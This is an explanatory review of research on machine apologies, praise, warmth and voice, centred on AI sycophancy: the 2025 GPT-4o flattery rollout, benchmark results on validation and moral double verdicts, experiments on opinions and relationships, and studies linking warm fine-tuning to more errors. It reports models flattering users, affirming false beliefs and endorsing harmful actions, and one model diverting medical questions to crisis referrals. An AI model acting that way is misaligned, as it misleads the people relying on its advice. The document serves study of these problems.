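A pilot who has seen a diagnostic aid get 40 of 50 diagnoses right can reasonably put its reliability at 80 per cent. One more error would make the record 40 out of 51, or 78.4 per cent, while one more success would make it 41 out of 51, or 80.4 per cent. The error should therefore lower the estimate about four times as much as the success would raise it. So people are not necessarily being unfair to machines when failures change their trust more than successes do. Abandoning this aid after one more mistake would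 be unfair, but a user who had seen only five diagnoses would have good reason to become much more wary after a mistake.

An apology gives the pilot none of these numbers. It is useful if the pilot has not noticed the error, because it then also serves as a correction. After that, the aid could show its record, or explain what went wrong in a way that helps the pilot predict the next failure. For example, "This diagnosis was wrong because the oil sensor reads low in extreme cold" gives the pilot a reason to check the aid in winter but keep using it in summer.

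## What does praise from a machine do to a person's judgement?

Unlike an apology, praise from a machine is about the user's work. It can change how good people think they are at a task, and so whether they check their work. In the 1990s Nass also tested what happens when a computer compliments its user.

### Praise that people know is meaningless

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received plain feedback, another received praise they believed was sincere, and a third received praise they knew was unrelated to how well they did.

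Afterwards, participants rated their mood, their own performance, the interaction and the computer. The people who knew the praise was meaningless still gave higher ratings on all four than the people who got plain feedback. Their ratings were similar to those of the group that believed the praise.

With about 14 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It could therefore have missed a smaller advantage of sincere praise over flattery. The study also had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass could compare their results only with earlier research on flattery between people.

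Lee (2008) later ran a test using a trivia game in which players knew that the computer might give wrong answers. Some players received only factual feedback, while others also received compliments. Lee also varied the computer's gender and whether it used a synthetic voice or text with a cartoon character. Lee reported results at least partly consistent with those of Fogg and Nass.

A machine can also flatter people by taking their side. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe a redesign of Microsoft's paper clip that asked users whether its help had been useful. If they clicked "no", it said this made it really angry and suggested complaining to Microsoft.

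### Praise in teaching software

Praise from a teacher can backfire. A pupil praised for solving an easy problem may conclude that the teacher expects little of them, and a pupil criticised for failing a hard one may conclude that the teacher thinks they can do better.

*Affective feedback from computers* (Mishra, 2006) repeated a 1986 study with a computer in place of the human evaluator. The computer praised or criticised people after they had succeeded at an easy task or failed at a hard one. Participants preferred praise in both cases. They seemed to take the comments at face value, without looking for an underlying judgement of themselves.

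If that is generally true, teaching software can praise a beginner's small successes without insulting them. But the beginner may also take empty praise seriously. In *AI's Honey Trap* (2024), Mishra argues that chatbots could make this worse because their praise is more sophisticated. But a chatbot that discusses an essay in detail may instead seem to have an opinion of the student who wrote it, so students may start to look for hidden judgements in its praise, as they do with teachers.

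### Why language models flatter

Companies train language models partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then adjusts the model to produce answers that this program scores higher. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in data sets of such comparisons. In pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones. The preferred answers were also slightly less direct.

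Training can magnify a small preference. In one common method, the best possible result for a given kind of answer is:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is how much higher a flattering answer scores than a plain one, and β sets how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55 per cent of the time, β is 0.1, and the model used to flatter in half its answers. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, which multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4, so the model would now flatter in 88 per cent of its answers. Real training also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy, which can limit flattery.

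In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, gives the company's early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

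OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

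The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small sample of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing models, and it trusted the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision. User ratings were a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery makes people like a model more. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

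### From giving way on facts to sparing feelings

The simplest tests of sycophancy use questions with known answers. A researcher questions a model, disagrees with its answer or states a false belief, and counts how often the model then agrees. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite one study in which models gave up their first answer for the user's in 58.2 per cent of cases, and another in which models agreed with users' errors 63.7 per cent of the time on average. A change of answer is not always sycophantic, because the user may be right, or the model may give different answers to the same question even when nobody disagrees with it.

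People often want advice on questions whose answers a researcher can't look up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or instead asking whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question.

ELEPHANT, the test that Cheng, Yu and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, covers such cases by treating sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, or public self-image. It measures four behaviours:

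- Validation: telling users that their feelings or views are right or understandable.
- Indirectness: hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear advice.
- Framing: accepting a doubtful assumption in the question.
- Moral sycophancy: siding with whichever party to a quarrel is asking.

For the first three, the score is the share of a model's replies that show the behaviour minus the share of human replies that do. A language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with human labels at least 83 per cent of the time. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the averages for 11 models were:

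| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models still showed the three behaviours 46 percentage points more often than people, on average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, as it validated these posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often.

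Part of the gap may come from the choice of human replies. For the forum posts, these were the top-voted comments, and strangers competing for votes may be blunter than a friend or counsellor.

The test for moral sycophancy avoids this problem by comparing a model's verdicts on two sides of the same story. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the person posting, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of the pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68 per cent for the small open model Llama-3-8B.

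Some of those double verdicts may be reasonable. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out. Clearing both is inconsistent only if one of them must be to blame. Each narrator also leaves out what they would rather not mention, so a person who read only one version might be swayed too.

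Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models give way on facts, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. A company that fixes one kind of sycophancy may therefore not fix the other.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT in 2026 to test four newer models. They put the same questions to each model through its public app and through its API, the interface for programmers that most researchers use. The table gives the share of results that counted as sycophantic, across all four behaviours.

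| Model | Public app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These are raw rates, with no human rate subtracted, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores. But they show that the behaviour was still common, and that tests through an API can understate how often the public sees it. A likely reason for the difference is that companies add hidden instructions to their apps to make conversations warmer, but the study could not identify the cause.

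DeepSeek was the exception because of its moral verdicts. It cleared both parties in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the API and 43 per cent through the app. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony may have encouraged consistent judgements, but that does not explain why the same company's model was so inconsistent through the API.

### Effects on people who ask for advice

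Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied both the models and their users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first counted how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. The models endorsed 51 per cent of the actions that the Reddit forum had condemned and 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including forging a former supervisor's signature.

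On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The paper reports that models did so "48% more", which appears to mean 48 percentage points more, or about 87 per cent of the time.

Simanaitis (2026) quotes a July letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparisons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had reported that their results for the forum posts held up when they used paid online workers' judgements instead.

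They then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

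| Experiment | People | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote letters to the other party in the quarrel. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters after criticism from the AI, and in 50 per cent after endorsement. Yet they rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the endorsing AI more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

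A reply's verdict affected how far people felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either. People trusted a reply less when a label led them to think an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

Every reply either endorsed or criticised the person, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels discussed in the live chat, and a participant who had done nothing wrong may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement, though people may find it easier to admit fault in a story than in their own lives.

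### Effects on opinions

Flattery can also affect political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people (designs described in Hedrih, 2026). In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions, and the rest talked about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

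Short conversations with validating chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher relative to others on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred the validating chatbots and thought them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased.

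The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only agreed or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main reason views became more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the validation without removing most of the effect on opinions.

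Ordinary chatbots may do less harm than ones instructed to agree. Human Progress quotes the abstract of a study in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The AI used flattering language and gave more arguments for the choice a person already leaned towards, but on average its advice moved people away from their first leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. This may be because the AI still mentioned some considerations that people had missed, which would fit Rathje's finding that the choice of facts matters more than the compliments.

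### When praise is useful

Encouragement has benefits. In walking tests, people cover more ground if someone tells them every 30 seconds that they are doing well. They already know how to walk, so they only need encouragement to keep going, but a student revising an essay also needs to know what is wrong with it.

*Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which 425 students in higher education received either AI feedback with motivational elements added or neutral feedback. Students found the encouraging version more helpful, and it made them less angry about being assessed. It did not significantly change the quality of their work or how much they engaged with the feedback. These results are a fair reason to make feedback encouraging, since students felt better and their work did not suffer, but they do not show that encouragement helps students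 learn.

Praise is useful only if it depends on the quality of the work. Suppose that half of a class's essays are good. If a tutoring program praises 90 per cent of the good essays and 80 per cent of the poor ones, an essay it praises has only a 53 per cent chance of being good. Another program gives less praise, but its praise is much more informative because it goes to 70 per cent of the good essays and 10 per cent of the poor ones. An essay praised by this program has an 87.5 per cent chance of being good.

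A developer can test for this by giving a model good and poor versions of the same essay and checking that its praise changes. They can also present one essay first as the user's own and then as a stranger's, and check that the praise stays the same.

Telling a model to flatter less can go wrong. In ELEPHANT, models told to be less validating where appropriate tended to apply the instruction everywhere or nowhere. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better against doubtful assumptions. On posts whose writers were at fault, GPT-4o had accepted the user's framing more often than people did, and this method cut the gap from 34 points to 16. But someone upset about a quarrel may not want to read two opposing cases.

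A model can instead be kind to someone while being candid about what they did, as in "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe your sister an apology." In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly style did not significantly weaken the effect of criticism, so designers need not make a model cold for it to be honest.

Warning users about flattery is less promising, because the people Fogg and Nass flattered knew that the computer's praise had nothing to do with their work and still thought they had done better.

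## Does a warm tone make a chatbot less accurate, or only seem so?

Warmth is the friendliness and care that a speaker appears to have. It could mislead users by making wrong answers more believable or more common. In their quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues controlled whether each reply took the user's side and varied its friendliness separately. A chatbot in ordinary use produces its tone and its verdict together, so a company that makes it friendlier may also change what it tells people.

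### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists describe people's impressions of others mainly in terms of warmth and competence. Warmth concerns intentions, such as whether someone is friendly and means to help, while competence concerns whether they can act on those intentions. Susan Fiske and colleagues used both in their stereotype content model, which describes how people see social groups. Many stereotypes are high on one and low on the other. People often regard the old as kind but not very capable, for example, and the rich as capable but cold. When people compare two groups, they also tend to assume that the friendlier one is less able, a pattern psychologists call compensation.

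If compensation applied to chatbots, a friendly one would seem less useful. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues varied the two qualities separately by instructing a Gemini 2.0 chatbot to show a low, medium or high level of each. All nine combinations were tried by 58 people, mostly students. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the lowest and highest levels.

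| Quality raised | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | +3.0 | No significant change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.3 |

These ratings show no sign of compensation. The warmer versions were rated slightly more useful, and warmth increased trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one. Nearly all of that increase came between low and medium warmth, so a designer has little to gain by making a friendly chatbot effusive. Competence mattered far more than warmth, though how much more depends on how incompetent the researchers made the worst version.

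Friendliness can also make agreement look insincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people talked to a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral. The chatbot also either moved towards the user's opinion or kept its own. Moving towards the user's opinion lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one. People seem to notice flattery when a chatbot both compliments them and agrees with them, and to take agreement from a neutral chatbot as an honest judgement.

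### When the friendly chatbot is wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a warm tone leads people to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

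When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. However, the odds rose almost as much when the chatbot was right, by a factor of 1.9, although that result just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, though this effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.08).

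Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers or change how often people checked. Checking was mostly habit, since 82 people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

Yazan's result appears to conflict with that of Pak and colleagues, who found that students accepted fewer false answers from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one. But Pak's chatbot used formal, distancing phrases such as "with respect", which resemble what Brown and Levinson call negative politeness. Yazan's paid compliments and offered companionship, which more closely resemble positive politeness. Formality may make readers more careful and friendliness may make them less so, but nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

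A larger study's results are consistent with Yazan's. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a question of a health chatbot that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and some of them may have clicked because they already had doubts.

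### Chatbots compared with doctors

Many people ask chatbots about their health, and raters often find the replies kinder than a doctor's. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 patient questions that physicians had answered on a public Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who did not know the source preferred the chatbot's reply in 79 per cent of evaluations. They rated 45 per cent of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the physicians'.

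The physicians were volunteers typing on a forum, and their replies averaged 52 words against the chatbot's 211, which left them little room for sympathy. The raters were not the patients, and nobody checked whether either kind of reply led to better care.

Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its source by labelling some replies falsely. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did this in 2024 with people who had described a difficult situation in their lives. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but they felt less heard when the label named an AI, whoever had written the reply. Some of the comfort therefore depends on believing that a person wrote the reply.

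Warmth can also help people persist. In 2002 Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard had people play a computer game rigged to stall. Afterwards, a program asked some of the players about their frustration and responded with sympathy. Those players then chose to play for longer than players whose program ignored their frustration or only let them report it. Persisting with a bad game is no benefit in itself, but the same effect could help someone about to abandon a course of exercises.

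A sympathetic chatbot may also lead people to disclose more. That is useful if the chatbot needs details of a symptom, but Kadambi and colleagues point out that users who confide in a chatbot as a friend are giving the information to a company.

### Training five models to be warmer

In all these experiments, researchers changed how an answer sounded and either kept its content fixed or ignored its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher asked whether training a model to be warm makes its answers worse (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026).

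The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They balanced the set across kinds of request, including some that ChatGPT had refused, so that training would not push the models towards one kind of task. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same.

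The researchers used the rewritten replies to fine-tune five models released in 2024: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning gives a finished model further training on a small set of examples. They measured warmth with a program that calculates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

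The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on all four tests.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Adjusted for differences between tests and models, the average rise in error rate was 7.43 percentage points, which is smaller than the figures in the headlines. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models and conditions, since the average rise on every test was below 10. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced the study by writing that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", which restates 30 points as 30 per cent. A model that falls from 80 to 50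 per cent correct has lost 30 points but 37.5 per cent of its correct answers.

Many of the errors were failures to contradict a myth. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

### Sad users and false beliefs

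The researchers then added a sentence to each question. Some sentences expressed an emotion, some described the user's relationship with the chatbot, and others stated how much depended on the answer. In a separate set, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
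|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When users expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened by 60 per cent. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is troubling for a chatbot meant to comfort people, because the users it is built for would get the least accurate answers.

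Ibrahim and colleagues describe the warm models as about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief, but these models were also wrong more often when the user expressed no belief. In the analysis of false beliefs, their error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. Only about 4 of those 11 points therefore reflect a greater tendency to give way to the user.

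### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other reasons why the warm models might have done worse. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but allowing for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models had not lost ability in general, since they did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the original models.

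For the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 per cent of the conditions. (The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had reported about 90 per cent, without GPT-4o.) If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to make a model less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

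The cold rewriting used as a control may itself improve accuracy, because short, direct examples could teach a model to answer test questions well. That would hide any damage done by the training itself. Training a model on the original replies, with no change of tone, would have shown how large that damage was.

The rewriting may also have introduced errors. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts, and they compared 50 of its 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. If it had blurred a correction in 3 per cent of the replies, or about 110, a random sample of 50 would have had about a 22 per cent chance of including none of them (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The models might then have learned to blur corrections directly from these examples, even if warmth itself did no harm.

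The last control suggests that this is not the full explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them on rewritten replies. Accuracy still fell in some conditions, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. The losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and error from people. Human writers often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings, so kind phrases and agreement tend to occur together in training text. The raters who help train models may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Either account would explain why errors increased further when users expressed sadness or false beliefs, but neither easily explains the 4.9-point increase in errors on ordinary trivia,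 where a correct answer would hurt nobody.

### Training without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied the missing control. They rebuilt the set of ChatGPT conversations at about ten times the size and made three versions. One kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and the third matched the tone to the subject. They trained three small models on each version, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

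| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at another. The training conversations run over many turns, while the tests mostly use single questions.

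This does not refute Ibrahim and colleagues, because the two key controls used models of different sizes. Shi's three models all had about 8 billion parameters, while the smallest in Ibrahim's cold-training control had 32 billion. Llama-8b was also the only model whose general knowledge suffered in Ibrahim's study, which suggests that small models are easier to damage. Shi's larger training set may also have done more harm. Fine-tuning alone could therefore explain the losses in small models, but it does not explain why the larger ones did worse after warm training than after cold. Someone would have to train a large model on the original replies to determine how much of its loss comes from warmth.

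Shi and colleagues also tested instructing models to be warm, with mixed results. A general instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73 to 62 per cent. The same instruction cut Llama's score in medical reasoning from 43 to 22 per cent but raised its score in mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt led it to reason more carefully.

Even without warm training, Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43 to 29 per cent when users expressed feelings, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering the question. A version trained to be warm lost only 4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found the reverse with sad users, though the warm version here had also been trained on medical questions.

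### Remedies

If the mismatch caused the drop in accuracy, training on more suitable examples should prevent it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as their tests and again made every reply warm. After training on these, average accuracy on the same three tests changed by a point or less. Training on similar questions would help a model in any tone, so this does not prove that warmth is harmless. But it does show that a developer can make a model warmer without a large loss of factual accuracy.

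Warm training still made models less honest. After the better-matched version, scores fell by 15 points on average on a test of whether models under pressure would contradict the answers they gave without it. Scores rose by 2 points on average when the training replies instead used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for false claims, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support, although they fell for two of the three models. The two training sets had the same questions, so the choice of tone probably explains most of the difference. However, matching the tone to the subject did not always make a model more empathetic, and using warm replies throughout did so more reliably.

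Another remedy changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers record the activity on examples that show a trait and others that don't, then subtract one average from the other. The difference gives them a direction in which to push the activity to strengthen or weaken the trait. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did this for warmth and sycophancy, mainly in Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

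| Change to the model | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, by simple addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but the intervention was weak and the model was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase. Reducing sycophancy made the model much colder. Mathematically separating the directions for warmth and sycophancy recovered about 40 per cent of the warmth lost under simple addition. In this model, at least, the two traits overlap but are not identical.

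Simple instructions work better on current models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight of these models separately for sycophancy and for coldness, which meant failing to acknowledge accurately what users had shared about themselves. Another model played the user, sending five messages and pushing back against the replies. The user might insist that the earth is flat and mention that friends have just humiliated them for saying so. A good reply would say that the earth is round and acknowledge the humiliation.

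With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Grok 4.6 was the exception, with the lowest rate of sycophancy (26.2 per cent) and the highest rate of coldness (26.4 per cent). An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic and colder. The researchers then wrote a third set of instructions that asked for both firmness about facts and warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show the largest contrast:

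| Instructions | Sycophantic conversations | Cold conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The combined instructions cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested, and none of the models became colder. In GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted the instructions to do well under their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

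### Is the cost inherent?

The better-matched examples and the combined instructions each improved warmth or truthfulness without harming the other, which suggests that most of the loss in accuracy comes from the method used rather than from warmth itself. A developer who fine-tunes a model on general conversations rewritten to be warm, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, should still expect more errors. That method is cheap and widely available, so the finding matters for companion apps even if larger companies can avoid the problem.

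Warmth and accuracy still conflict somewhat when the truth is unwelcome. Putting accuracy first made models 5 to 18 points less sycophantic than asking for accuracy and warmth together. A model comforting someone has more opportunities to agree with them when they are wrong, and it has to be kind about their feelings without changing what it says about the facts.

Developers can check whether a warmer tone makes a model less accurate by asking it the same factual questions before and after the change, including versions in which the user is sad or suggests a wrong answer. Ibrahim's warm models passed the standard tests of ability, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the extra errors. Developers would also need to test the model with users, because a warmer chatbot may persuade more of them to accept its errors even if it is no less accurate than before.

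## Do gendered and deferential voices change how people treat a machine's advice?

Listeners usually hear a machine's voice as a man's or a woman's. Aircraft designers had to choose between a male and a female voice for spoken warnings decades before anyone built a talking assistant, because pilots must notice the warnings amid radio traffic.

### Warnings in the cockpit

In the 1970s, engineers at McDonnell Douglas found that pilots reacted too slowly to warning lights in the new F-15 fighter, so they added spoken warnings recorded by an actress, Kim Crow. Bell writes in *Bitching Betty Speaks* that the engineers reportedly expected a woman's voice to stand out to male pilots. After a test flight, one pilot called the voice "Bitching Betty", and the nickname stuck.

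Many people in aviation came to believe that women's voices were easier to hear. Judy Edworthy, who studies auditory warnings at the University of Plymouth, said that acoustics had nothing to do with it and that men noticed these voices because few women worked in aviation (quoted in Jonsson and Dahlback, 2011). If so, the advantage should shrink as more women become pilots and air traffic controllers.

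Robert Arrabito, a Canadian defence scientist, ran some of the main tests. In *The Relation Of Vocal Emotions And Gender To Convey Urgency* (2001), 52 people did a visual tracking task and pressed a button to identify each spoken warning, such as "climb" or "gear". A man and a woman had each recorded every warning in emotional, monotone and whispered styles. In the preliminary results, people responded to the woman's voice 45 milliseconds sooner, about the time a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes to cover 11 metres.

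Arrabito's later experiments did not confirm this advantage. According to Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016), the speaker's sex made no difference in a quiet room. Against a babble of speech that imitated radio traffic, men and women alike identified warnings fastest and most accurately in the man's voice, provided he did not whisper.

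Each comparison used only one male and one female speaker, so the results may reflect how clearly those two people spoke. An experimenter would need many speakers of each sex to learn about men's and women's voices in general, and Arrabito also warned against generalising.

Designers have better evidence to guide their choice of words and tone. Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) cite research showing that "danger" sounds more urgent than "attention", and that an urgent tone makes a phrase seem more urgent. Edworthy and colleagues found in 2003 that knowing a speaker's sex did not change how urgent people thought a warning was. They recommended choosing a voice whose frequencies overlap little with the background noise.

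### Stereotypes about talking computers

A pilot only has to hear and recognise a warning, but a person taking advice also has to believe it. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people would apply gender stereotypes to a computer when its voice was the only clue to gender. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught forty people about technology and about love and relationships, and then another computer with a different voice praised the teaching.

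People found a computer's praise more convincing in a man's voice. They also rated a female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and less informative about technology than a male-voiced one. Afterwards, all of them said that the voice made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

The experiment was small. If each person heard only one tutor, it compared groups of about 20 people, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. Like the same-computer experiments on politeness, it may have exaggerated the effect.

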